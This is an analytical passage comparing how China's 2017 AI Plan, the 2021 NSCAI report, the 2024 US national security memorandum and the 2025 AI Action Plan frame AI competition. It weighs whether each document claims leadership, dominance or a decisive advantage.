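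He also called the faster development of AI an important "strategic handhold" (战略抓手, *zhanlüe zhuashou*) for gaining the initiative (主动权, *zhudongquan*) in global competition in science and technology. Chinese officials use "handhold" for any practical means of getting a large task moving, and they normally have several. In *Weekly Report 2|4 10.27.2018-11.2.2018*, Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018) shortened the passage and described AI as a tool for China "to win in global competition". The verb "win" is defensible, but omitting "the initiative" changes the meaning from gaining freedom of action to winning the competition.

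Like the Plan, Xi paired front-rank theory with the high ground in core technology, though DigiChina translated the latter phrase as "high ground" this time instead of "commanding heights". He also told officials to pay close attention to China's shortcomings and make sure that the country controlled the critical AI technologies itself. Much of the speech concerned the domestic economy, which was moving from fast growth to what he called high-quality development, and the use of AI in schools, hospitals, transport and care for the elderly. In April 2025, at the only other Politburo study session on AI, he still acknowledged weak points in basic theory and core technology (translated in CSET, 2025).

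Journalists interpreted the 2018 session in very different ways. China Daily's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018) presented it as a story about growth. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP saw a "continued ambition for technological dominance", which was its own phrase, not Xi's. On the day of the session, Bishop (2018), the writer of a widely read newsletter on Chinese politics, concluded that the Party clearly saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, whose winner would have "massive economic, social and military advantages". Bishop's reading comes closest to attributing a belief in decisive advantage to the Chinese leadership. He may have been right about what the leaders thought, but the readout doesn't mention a winner or what one would gain.

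### A bid for supremacy or a plan for catching up

Readers who see the Plan as a bid for supremacy have a respectable case. Its goal for 2030 goes beyond parity and is expressed in a military image. The Plan also calls for China to "lead the world in new trends" in AI, in DigiChina's rendering, and encourages Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international standards. It calls for AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. If developed countries were trying to gain control of the field, as the Plan states, China would hardly have accepted that. Elsa Kania, in the 2017 analysis by Creemers and colleagues, judged that China had the potential to surpass the United States and clearly aspired to lead the world in the next generation of AI. The Plan's phrases are conventional but could still be sincere,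 since a government may repeat a formula for years because it means it.

The case for reading the Plan as an effort to catch up begins with the long list of gaps China had to close, including its need for foreign chips, algorithms and teachers, before it could think of dominating anyone. The schedule set aside the first three years for drawing level. Rogier Creemers placed the Plan in a Chinese planning tradition that starts from a "dominant contradiction" and derives smaller problems from it. At that time, the contradiction was between people's material needs and the country's lagging productivity. AI was to help with costs such as health care for an ageing population. Creemers thought it would be a mistake to see the Plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination".

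The follow-up was also fairly practical. The industry ministry's plan for the period to 2020 contained some concrete measures of progress, as DigiChina's *Translation: Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) noted. In October 2018, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu gave a lecture to China's legislature in which he listed the national AI strategies of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia before China's own, according to DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. His list makes the Plan look like one of many national strategies.

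The aim of catching up explains most of the Plan's contents, including nearly everything assigned to a ministry or given a budget. It does not fully explain the 2030 goal, because a country that only wanted to draw level could have stopped at the first step. The two readings are compatible if the Plan's aim was for China to catch up and then join the leading countries, perhaps in first place. On the scale from competitive advantage to decisive advantage, that is a claim of leadership. "Commanding heights" is the only phrase about China's own aims that suggests dominance, and the Plan does not mention making other countries depend on Chinese technology.

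The Plan sets its last goals for 2030 but treats them as preparation for further ones. Reaching them would "lay an important foundation" for China to enter the front ranks of innovative countries and become an economic power. The Plan also calls for AI to start a new cycle of growth for the coming decade or even several decades, which could extend well past 2030. It does not name the United States, the obvious opponent in any race.

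First-mover advantage is the closest the plan comes to the idea of a self-reinforcing lead. The plan describes no mechanism for such a lead and does not mention AI systems taking over AI research. It does describe "chain" breakthroughs, in which progress in AI sets off progress elsewhere in the economy, but other countries can benefit from those too. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster noted in 2017 that many AI applications depended on data from one language or culture, so a Chinese company with unmatched skill in processing Chinese might have no advantage in other languages. Models that work in dozens of languages have since weakened this example, but their broader point, that a single country would find it hard to lead in every part of so varied a field, also counts against a self-reinforcing lead.

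The Plan repeatedly describes converting AI into other kinds of power, by using it to raise productivity, improve government, strengthen national defence and make the country more competitive overall. It presents AI as an addition to China's "comprehensive national power" (综合国力, *zonghe guoli*), a standard term for the sum of a country's economic, military, scientific and other strengths. It never suggests that AI would cancel out a rival's army, alliances or wealth, so it does not describe overriding conversion.

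The Plan does not say what would happen to countries that fell behind China, or whether they could recover. It assumes that a country that is behind can catch up, although its phrase "major historic opportunity" might suggest that those who miss the opportunity lose it for good. The Plan acknowledges that China was behind in theory, algorithms and chips, and expects it to reach the front within thirteen years by "leapfrog development" (跨越式发展, *kuayueshi fazhan*), which only works if the leading countries can lose their lead.

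## "Winning" in the National Security Commission's 2021 report

The Chinese planners of 2017 set levels for the country to reach by certain years, while the American commissioners of 2021 wrote about winning several different contests. The preface to NSCAI's report presents its recommendations as a strategy for "winning the AI era". The executive summary also urges the United States to win the technology competition, the global competition for talent and "associated technologies competitions" in fields such as biotechnology, quantum computing and robotics. A country could win the competition for talent, at least for a while, by attracting more foreign engineers than any other country. It is much less clear what winning an era would involve, and neither text defines it.

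### What had to be won, by whom and by when

The report's most direct statement is in its opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where Eric Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". Schmidt, the chair, had run Google, and Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defence. They exempted some research, such as the search for vaccines, in which they wanted the United States to race together with its partners.

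NSCAI's *Chapter 9* assigned the task first to the federal government, which "must embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". To that end, the commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the Vice President. They also wanted Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work called for perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories and expected the eventual total to reach hundreds of billions. Companies, universities and allies would have to help, but the commissioners denied that they were calling for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

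The commissioners set 2025 as the deadline for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready", with a common digital infrastructure and a workforce able to use it. They also warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade, or by about 2031, but gave no date for an American victory.

### China as a peer

Schmidt and Work described China as an AI peer in many areas and the leader in some applications. The commissioners were slightly more guarded in Chapter 9. They noted that the leading indexes of AI progress generally still put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had a reasonable chance of becoming the main centre of AI innovation. They cited Chinese companies' 5G networks abroad and advances in language processing and facial recognition, the country's many respected research papers, and its government's AI plans.

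The Commission added that none of this would be a security concern if China did not have a single-party authoritarian government that threatened American interests. By that reasoning, an equally strong Japan or Britain would presumably have been only a commercial problem. The Commission's case for winning therefore rested on its view of China as well as its view of the technology.

The commissioners approved the report at a public meeting on 1 March 2021. Schmidt, the Commission's chair, said there that the United States was ahead but that China was catching up, and he doubted that the Chinese "will allow us to get significantly ahead", according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). A decisive advantage would normally require a very large lead, and Schmidt seems to have doubted that the United States could get one.

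### From faster science to world leadership

The Commission gave a three-step argument for treating AI as more than another important industry: AI speeds up all science and industry, a lead in AI therefore spreads to every other field, and a country that loses in AI therefore also loses its economic and military primacy. The Commission gave reasons for the first step, mostly assumed the second, and argued for only part of the third.

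Schmidt and Work reasoned that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act more quickly and accurately than a person has "a competitive advantage in any field". They pointed to biology, medicine and astrophysics, where scientists were already using AI to make discoveries. These examples make it plausible that AI speeds up research in general, but they are too few to show that every field will benefit.

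The leading country will not necessarily benefit most. If AI speeds up research everywhere, the country in second place gains too, and a lead in AI spreads to other fields only if the leader gains more or keeps others from using the same tools. Schmidt and Work described AI as often open-source and "diffusing rapidly", which suggests that followers would get the tools fairly soon. The executive summary does say that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", which would favor the leader, but the commissioners listed this among the things "we know" and did not argue for it.

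The commission came closest to giving a reason when its chairs worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs, because the need for data and computing power was rising so fast. High costs could explain why most countries would drop out at the frontier, but not why China, one of those powerful states, would.

The commissioners wrote that leadership in AI is "necessary but not sufficient" for overall technological leadership, because AI depends on other technologies as well as enabling them. They wanted the United States to lead in eight fields, including AI, chips, additive manufacturing and energy storage.

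NSCAI's *The Final Report* does argue for military primacy, on the grounds that people cannot react fast enough to stop drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks that operate at machine speed, so an army without AI would be at the mercy of one that had it. This is a strong argument for adopting AI but a weaker one for inventing it first. The executive summary warns that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade "if they do not accelerate the adoption of AI". According to a chapter summary, even a military with the right technology would be at a disadvantage on the battlefield if it used the wrong concepts and operations. A country that led in research could still lose for this reason.

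The commissioners largely assert the economic half of the step rather than argue for it. They called technological predominance "the backbone" of American economic and military power and wrote that it was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. In Chapter 9, they wrote that whichever country has the sturdiest and most productive economy will be "best positioned" to "seize the mantle of world leadership". That sentence attributes world leadership to a strong economy without mentioning AI, so the reader has to supply the premise that the leader in AI will have the strongest economy. "Best positioned" also describes good odds, not a guaranteed result. Just before that sentence, the commissioners called AI "a new pillar of strategic competition" that heightens competition in the existing pillars, which implies that the older sources of strength would still count.

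### The "much larger game"

NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) puts the argument more dramatically: whoever wins the AI competition "will be positioned to win a much larger game". The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's archive of technical reports, holds the document. The line is therefore not from the final report's opening letter or executive summary, and quotations of it should give the earlier date.

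In 2020 the co-chairs called this the "one big idea" they wanted to convey. Their main reason was that AI was accelerating every field of science and engineering, and that the whole innovation base behind the economy and national security would use it. They mentioned an AI-powered system that had shot down a cruise missile in a US military test, and a program that had beaten an experienced fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight. These examples support only the first step of the argument. The co-chairs did not define the larger game, though they had just described a competition that combined economic competitiveness, great-power rivalry and a contest between authoritarianism and democracy.

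The full sentence is milder than the excerpt. Its possible winners are "countries, companies, and researchers", so several could win at once, and being well positioned doesn't guarantee winning the larger game. The commissioners reused other parts of the 2020 letter in 2021, including a long sentence about the investments and partnerships that would set "America's strategic course", but they left the "larger game" out of the same passage in the executive summary. They may have found it too strong or just wanted a fresh opening.

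### Cooperation as a condition of winning

Chapter 9 lists White House leadership and a set of principles for "continued cooperation with competitors" as the two prerequisites for winning the AI competition. The commissioners wrote that severing ties with China could be costly for Americans, and that relationships between the two countries' researchers and companies were often mutually beneficial and helped the whole field advance. They recommended "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors, rather than full decoupling, to reduce illicit technology transfer and protect industries that matter to national security. Klein's news report *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* opens with this refusal to decouple completely.

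NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) also proposed regular high-level talks with China on science and technology, led by the State Department. It suggested joint work on climate change, public health and natural disasters, with exchanges of staff and shared data. It presented cooperation as a complement to competition and said the United States should cooperate only when doing so served its interests, and "from a position of strength".

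NSCAI's *Chapter 4* proposes separate talks with China on military AI, insulated from changes in the wider relationship. It notes that China had resisted a strategic security dialogue for nearly a decade but had recently shown signs of interest in discussing military AI. It also calls on the United States to declare that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. A table in the chapter's full text raises the possibility of sharing with both countries the design features that stop unauthorised users from operating an autonomous weapon.

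The commissioners wanted much closer ties with allies. In NSCAI's *Chapter 15*, they wrote that the United States "cannot compete" with authoritarian rivals' technological ambitions if it acts alone. They proposed a coalition of like-minded countries and a multilateral AI research institute on American soil, for which the United States would pay the start-up costs. They described a victory shared by a group of democracies under American leadership. In the same chapter, they expressed a fear of Chinese dominance, warning that Beijing was gaining "strategic leverage" over countries that used Chinese technology and infrastructure.

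### Objections in 2021

Several critics objected to the idea of a race. Jim Naureckas, the editor of the media watchdog FAIR, told Salon (2021) that it was irresponsible to frame AI development as an "arms race". Salon acknowledged that the term does not appear in the report, but thought the framing evoked it. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* later claimed that the Commission had declared an arms race, and quoted a sentence warning that the United States would probably "lose its leadership position in AI to China". That sentence is about rank, and the critics have a better case when they point to the report's general tone and its many uses of "win".

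Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, wrote a critique for the AI Now Institute of six premises that the Commission had left unexamined (Hendrix, 2021, *AI and National Security*). Her general complaint applies to the commissioners' assumption that a lead in AI would bring a lead in everything else.

Others asked who benefited from the report, since Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all had people on the fifteen-member Commission. A judge ordered the Commission to open its meetings and records only after a privacy group sued. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a commissioner, replied that the Commission had consulted academics and civil society, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about relations with the private sector. He and Google's Andrew Moore abstained on chapters 2 and 11, according to VentureBeat's *National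 Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Those chapters concern the foundations of future defence and AI innovation. The abstentions reduce the conflict of interest over particular spending proposals but not over chapter 9, which contains much of the case for a national contest that would bring technology companies more public money.

The Commission replied most fully to campaigners who wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It argued that states had not agreed on a definition, that inspectors could not verify compliance without seeing the weapons' code, and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. It was open to narrower agreements if verification became possible.

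CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) praised the report as the start of a national strategy for technology in general, and stressed that it was "about more than AI".

### How far the claim goes

Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, gave the strongest reading of the Commission's claim. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) saw a Cold War character in how the January 2021 draft treated AI as "the determining factor in the outcome of future conflicts". He quoted a passage predicting that battlefield advantage would shift from the size of forces and their armaments to data, computing power and algorithms. If AI determined who won wars, a lead in it would give a country enough power to override a rival's other strengths.

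The passage does not go quite that far, because an advantage in battle need not decide a war between nuclear powers. The commissioners' proposals on nuclear weapons also count against Klare's reading. The commissioners wanted talks with China because AI-enabled weapons, especially untested ones, could accidentally escalate a conflict. That danger would matter much less if a lead in AI could cancel out a rival's nuclear forces. Klare himself reported that the commissioners had adopted, in some form, all the recommendations a group of arms control experts had made to them on this subject.

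The executive summary nearly rules out an end point. The commissioners wrote that "The race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon". They mainly meant that AI is not a single breakthrough, but a contest without one also has no obvious finish line. Their draft executive order would have required a new National Technology Strategy every year, so that the United States would "retain leadership" in critical technologies. Leadership is also the level of claim that best fits the report as a whole.

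The Commission claimed that an AI lead reinforces itself when it remarked that advances build on themselves. But its account of China suggests that this effect is limited, since the United States had the earlier lead and China was closing the gap. Even if the United States wasted its head start by spending too little, as the commissioners could argue, a lead that needs so much public money to survive is not reinforcing itself very strongly.

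The commissioners did not claim that a country that fell behind could never recover. Schmidt and Work warned that America's "room for maneuver is shrinking", which suggests delay would be harmful. But in their policy on chips, the commissioners assumed that recovery was possible. The United States had led chipmaking for decades and then come to rely almost entirely on foreign factories for the most advanced chips. The commissioners proposed to rebuild production at home, at high cost, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China.

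## "Leadership" in the 2024 national security memorandum

The Commission's proposal to stay two generations ahead of China in chips followed the established American practice of keeping a limited lead. Eighteen months later, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that practice. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech of 16 September, he said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" no longer suited the times, and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

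The same administration issued the 2024 memorandum two years later. The memorandum also calls for the United States to be ahead, but it adds a condition for success that has little to do with the size of the lead.

### From a fixed distance to the largest possible lead

Sullivan called the older approach to export controls a "sliding scale". For example, if a new generation of chips arrives every two years and the government lets a rival buy anything two generations old, the rival will always be about four years behind, but its chips will keep improving. Under this approach, officials who have secured that gap have no reason to widen it.

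A policy of keeping the largest possible lead has no such stopping point. It gives officials a reason to slow the rival as well as speed up development at home, and every advance by the rival counts as a loss, even if the leader is still far ahead. The chip controls of October 2022 came three weeks after the speech.

Someone might want the largest possible lead over China because they think AI will settle the rivalry, or only because they think each extra year of lead adds a little security. Sullivan's stated reasons fit the more modest belief. He wanted a large lead in chips because so many other technologies depend on them. He also called computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers", and said leadership in each was a national security imperative. Hardly anyone expects clean energy to leave a rival defenceless, so calling leadership an imperative need not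 mean that he expected it to settle the rivalry.

In the speech, Sullivan also described a use of controls that goes beyond staying ahead. He said that controls on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and that such controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time. Russia nevertheless kept fighting in Ukraine for years afterwards.

Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology policy on Sullivan's staff, explained the new doctrine two weeks later at the event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He said it aimed to "extend absolute advantage". He thought controls made sense only for technologies that a rival could not copy quickly, such as the machines that make advanced chips. He added twice that a rival could still develop them, at great cost and over a long time. The doctrine therefore aimed to delay China, which Chhabra thought might eventually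 catch up.

In October 2022 Sullivan called the 2020s "a decisive decade for shaping the terms of competition", according to Responsible Statecraft's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2022), which implies that the competition would continue on those terms afterwards. He later told Schneider, in the interview *Jake Sullivan*, that the administration had designed its chip controls to protect the most advanced technology without setting off an escalation that could harm the United States. "As large as possible" evidently meant as large as the administration could manage at an acceptable risk.

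### The memorandum's words for being ahead

The memorandum's first objective was for the United States to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The adjectives narrow this objective, because a country with the most powerful models but no reliable way to test them would not meet it. Vivek Chilukuri, who helped annotate the text for CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), made a similar point about the aim of leading in the "responsible application" of AI to national security, calling the emphasis subtle but essential.

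The memorandum describes the American lead in AI as one that could slip. It says the country has a "head start" and a "competitive edge" that would be at risk without government help, because competitors are working hard to catch up and might soon devote more resources to research than American developers could match on their own. To "retain its lead", according to the memorandum, the United States must keep making the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing facilities. It must also keep foreign spies away from its companies' work to "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities".

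The Biden administration said that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to use AI. Daniel Castro, an American technology policy analyst, put this more dramatically in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024), writing that the administration took seriously the threat of losing the global AI race. The memorandum does not mention a race, and a country that loses ground is still competing and may still be ahead.

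The 2024 national security memorandum lists three ways in which leadership in responsible AI would benefit national security: enabling useful applications, promoting economic growth and helping to avoid "strategic surprise". None of these amounts to prevailing over China. Avoiding surprise is the most military of the three, and it is defensive.

The memorandum uses the phrase "decisive edge" only in a sentence about history, which says that American national security institutions pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion to gain such an edge. The next paragraph introduces AI as "an era-defining technology", so a reader could reasonably infer that AI belongs on the same list. But the examples set a fairly low standard for a decisive edge, because Britain and Germany both had radar in the Second World War, and the Soviet Union built its own nuclear submarines and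 navigation satellites. The memorandum also tells the government to "act decisively" in adopting AI, which refers only to the government's own speed and resolve.

In June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11, in which the White House applied "decisive" to AI itself, promising a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The word may have its ordinary military sense there, since the surrounding paragraph is about equipping American forces, but the Biden text contains no comparable promise. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 has "AI dominance" in a heading and "AI leadership" in the sentence below it, as if the two were interchangeable. Despite the changes in wording, Michael Horowitz's assessment for CFR found more continuity than change in the policies that affect national security agencies.

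### Success in technology and in norms

The memorandum also states that American success will be measured by the "preeminence" of the country's technology and innovation, and by its leadership in developing effective global norms and engaging with institutions rooted in international law, human rights and democratic values. "Preeminence" means ranking above everyone else, so the first measure is a plain claim to leadership in technology.

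Biden had introduced the idea a year earlier. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he wrote that American leadership was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and that it also meant inventing safeguards and promoting them abroad. The order told the government to seek common safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In its guiding principles, Biden used the word "dominant" for large firms, which he wanted the government to prevent from using their control of chips, cloud storage or data to hold back smaller ones.

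Setting effective AI norms, unlike building the best models, requires other countries to go along. For some norms, such as limits on AI in nuclear command, those countries must include China. Biden accordingly told the State Department to write a strategy for promoting AI norms and to include guidance on engaging with competitors. When Sullivan (2024) launched the memorandum in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, he mentioned that China had co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, an American initiative. Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva that May to discuss the risks of AI. Part of American success therefore depended on China's cooperation, which would make little sense in a plan to overpower China.

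Because Biden's standard for leadership also includes norms, the United States could lead in technology and still fail to meet it. Geoffrey Gertz, another of the CNAS annotators, warned that recent American decisions about which countries could import advanced chips had raised fears that Washington would dictate who gets advanced AI. Some governments had responded by trying to build "sovereign AI". Such controls could count as a success under a purely technological standard for as long as they preserved the American lead, but they could also set the country back under Biden's.

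Still, the norms he had in mind were not neutral, because the Chinese government could hardly lead in promoting democratic values without changing its political system. Sam Howell, also writing for CNAS, argued that the first country to develop and deploy powerful technologies gains an advantage in deciding which values those technologies serve. If she is right, leadership in norms depends largely on leadership in technology.

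The memorandum does not state how much weight each condition should have. Its section on international norms gives agencies one task, the State Department's strategy, which was due on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The section on American AI capabilities gives them about thirty, but more than half of those concern the risks of AI, such as testing whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon. The safety language in the first objective was therefore backed by many specific tasks.

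### Dominance in softer words, or a different aim

"Leadership" was arguably a polite name for dominance. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the evening before the memorandum's release, an unnamed senior official told reporters that the United States already had "a dominant market share" in AI. Another said that the country had to "out-compete our adversaries". CSIS noted that China was the main competitor, though the memorandum never names it, and that most of the document details how the United States intended to outcompete it.

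The best evidence for this view concerns countries other than China. In the launch speech, Sullivan said he wanted the United States to be "the technology partner of choice" around the world. He also previewed a policy on AI diffusion that would govern exports of the most advanced chips and set safety and security standards for foreign partnerships with American AI companies. A country that needed those chips and had no other supplier would have to accept the standards the United States set.

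The other view is that the administration wanted to be ahead as a means to other ends. Biden's memorandum calls for "equitable access to AI's benefits" and for developing AI jointly with selected allies. Sullivan argued that Americans could not lead the world if people did not trust their systems. Asked in January 2025 about the greatest threat to national security, he replied that AI would work either for the United States or against it, and added, "We have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. The same month, Harris (2025) said in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* that the United States had to "remain the global leader on AI" so that people would use it in the public interest. She used the mildest of the available terms to describe the order's purpose, which was to maintain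 the country's "competitive advantage".

After leaving office, Sullivan described the administration's approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to avoid conflict. 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* calls this "managed competition". Sullivan thought this approach could continue even after very powerful AI arrived. Someone who expected such AI to give its first owner a decisive advantage would find that hard to believe, because the advantage would end the competition. Sullivan was describing his own policy, but his account fits what he said in office.

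The stated aim seems different from dominance, because the administration wanted other countries to agree to American leadership as well as to rank below the United States. But its chip policy worked against getting that agreement, because export licences can make countries comply when they have no alternative and also encourage them to look for one.

### Leadership, not decisive advantage

Biden's memorandum asks agencies to report on their progress every year for at least five years, but it does not describe an event that would complete the work. Sullivan closed his launch speech by telling an audience of military and intelligence professionals that "we will win the competition for the 21st century". He did not say what achievement would count as winning, and the only date his phrase implies is the end of the century.

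The memorandum treats the American lead as something that needs constant support, which is nearly the opposite of a self-reinforcing lead. It lists "compounding algorithmic improvements" among the causes of recent progress but does not suggest that only the leader would benefit from them. Sullivan told his audience that some experts expected AI capabilities to build on themselves and grow exponentially within the decade, while others expected a plateau. He did not choose between these forecasts and said the government had to prepare for the whole range.

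The administration came closest to the strong claim when it discussed converting AI into military power. The memorandum describes AI as likely to affect almost every domain that matters to national security. Sullivan warned that a rival's AI could reduce or entirely erode advantages the United States had built over decades in space and undersea operations. Undersea operations include missile submarines, the part of a nuclear force that is hardest to destroy. An AI that could find them might threaten a country's ability to retaliate, though Sullivan did not take the argument that far.

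Sullivan was more worried that the United States would fail to put its lead to use. In the launch speech, he compared the country to a team that has the best players but loses because it keeps them on the bench. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that even if the best American laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, the lead would matter little if the Pentagon was five to ten years behind private companies in adopting AI. The memorandum also counts the country's allies as a separate source of "significant advantages over competitors", so it does not assume that AI will make other strengths irrelevant.

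Neither the memorandum nor the speech describes a loss from which the United States or China could never recover. Sullivan's strongest warning of this kind was that developing countries that adopted Chinese digital infrastructure could find it "expensive and difficult" to turn back. The memorandum bases much of its case for action on the risk that China will catch up in AI, which assumes that a country that is behind can do so.

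## "Dominance" in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The 2024 memorandum was still in force when President Trump set a different goal for AI policy. In Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Action Plan, published six months later, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race to achieve such dominance. Neither document defines "dominance", and the order's "Definition" section covers only "artificial intelligence".

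### From "leadership position" to "dominance"

Trump had used the same two verbs in his first term. Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), made it policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "scientific, technological, and economic leadership position" in AI research and deployment. In 2025 he kept the verbs but replaced "leadership position" with "dominance", and he no longer specified the kind of lead or the activities it covered.

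The 2019 order also told agencies to build public trust in AI, protect civil liberties and privacy, and work with foreign partners and allies. None of this is in the 2025 order, which instead calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The 2019 order was already competitive, aiming to open foreign markets to American AI companies and keep critical technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The 2025 order doesn't mention any foreign rival or ally.

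"Dominance" appears only once in the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14179, in the sentence that sets the policy. The title uses "leadership", as does the statement of purpose, where Trump promised to "retain global leadership" in AI. The order may use the two words as synonyms, but it directed three advisers to write an action plan to achieve that policy, so dominance became the Action Plan's official goal.

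"Sustain" implies that the United States was already dominant in January 2025, whereas a race to "achieve" dominance implies that it was not. The Action Plan uses both ideas in one paragraph, since it also describes the order as a call to "retain dominance in this global race".

### The argument from the largest ecosystem

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes its case for dominance in two sentences on the first page. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem (the chips, data centres, models, applications, developers and customers that depend on one another) "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". It says the United States and its allies must therefore win the AI race, just as the United States won the space race. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks, his AI adviser, and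 Marco Rubio, his national security adviser.

The AI Action Plan did not explain why the largest ecosystem would set the standards. One plausible reason is that programmers write software for the chips most customers own, and customers then buy the chips that run the most software. Such habits can become a standard without a committee's approval, while formal standards depend more on negotiation among governments and companies. In its chapter on diplomacy, the plan complained that Chinese companies had influenced international bodies while trying to shape standards for facial recognition. It also said that the United States led the world in data centres, computing hardware and models. If both statements are true, having the strongest ecosystem had not been enough to control those standards.

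The economic benefits are easy to believe, because a company whose product becomes the standard sells more of it. The military benefits do not follow from standards in the same way. The AI Action Plan says elsewhere that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its "global military preeminence", so the military gain depends on what the Pentagon does with the technology.

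The conclusion that the United States must therefore win needs a further premise about how badly the runner-up would do. America's AI Action Plan describes the winner's benefits as "broad" but not as exclusive, and a country with the second-largest ecosystem might also grow richer and better armed. The space race is a poor guide to how the runner-up would do, because it left Soviet power intact.

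A summary on ai.gov, the administration's AI website, repeats the argument but refers to "economic and security benefits", with "security" replacing the plan's "military". "Security" is broader and sounds more defensive, since it could include protecting hospitals from hackers. The summary also omits the plan's mention of allies and includes the promise that "our Nation will win". The White House did not explain either change, and an editor may simply have been shortening the text.

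### "Unquestioned and unchallenged"

In a quotation placed before the plan's introduction, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, "unchallenged" means that no other country is competing. He was speaking of "transformative technologies such as artificial intelligence", so he wanted dominance in technology generally.

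The rest of the plan is less sweeping. It assumes that there will be challengers and admits that the United States is behind in some areas. It says that China has rapidly built out its electricity grid while American capacity has stagnated, and that other countries have "raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data.

After the epigraph, the AI Action Plan uses the word "dominance" five times, not counting the name of a White House energy council. Three of these uses are in the introduction. The other two are at the start of the infrastructure chapter, in a discussion of the shortage of electricity and the danger of building data centres with an adversary's equipment. The word does not appear in the chapter on diplomacy and security, which deals most directly with other countries. That chapter refers to succeeding in a "global AI competition" and turning the American advantage into "an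 enduring global alliance".

### What the 103 actions would do

The plan contains 103 recommended actions: 58 on innovation, 29 on infrastructure and 16 on diplomacy and security. None of them contains the word "dominance". The table below groups them roughly by main subject, though a few could go in more than one row.

| Main subject | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals, including export controls and allied cooperation on them | 13 | New controls on parts of chipmaking machines |
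| Training and the labour market | 12 | More apprenticeships for data centre trades |
| Loosening or speeding up domestic rules and permits | 10 | Exempting data centres from some environmental reviews |
| The electricity grid | 4 | Keeping existing power stations open |
| Promoting exports of American AI | 1 | Packages of chips, models and applications for foreign buyers |
| Other, mainly research, data, testing, cybersecurity and government use | 63 | Tests of AI systems in farming and transport |

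The only action that names China calls for government testers to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Another appears under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", but its text refers to "authoritarian influence". Most of the thirteen actions on rivals concern export controls or similar protections, which in practice apply mainly to China.

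The count understates the importance of exports, because a single recommendation can launch a large programme. On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that Kratsios told the House Science Committee in January 2026 that the plan had three main aims: to clear away obstacles to innovation, to make the country dominant in energy and to sell American technology abroad. The first two are mostly domestic.

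The Wilson Center, in a review sympathetic to the plan, found that by 27 August 2026 the government had completed a public administrative step for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. Another nine were in progress, and the Center could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for the export programme but had not publicly named any priority packages, so American companies' market position abroad at that point was not a result of the programme.

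### Market share or power over rivals

For most countries, the plan's "dominance" would mean buying American AI. The plan aims to make American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and proposes selling the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The web version, *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that Americans should find uses for AI "that the world wants to emulate", which other countries could do without accepting American terms.

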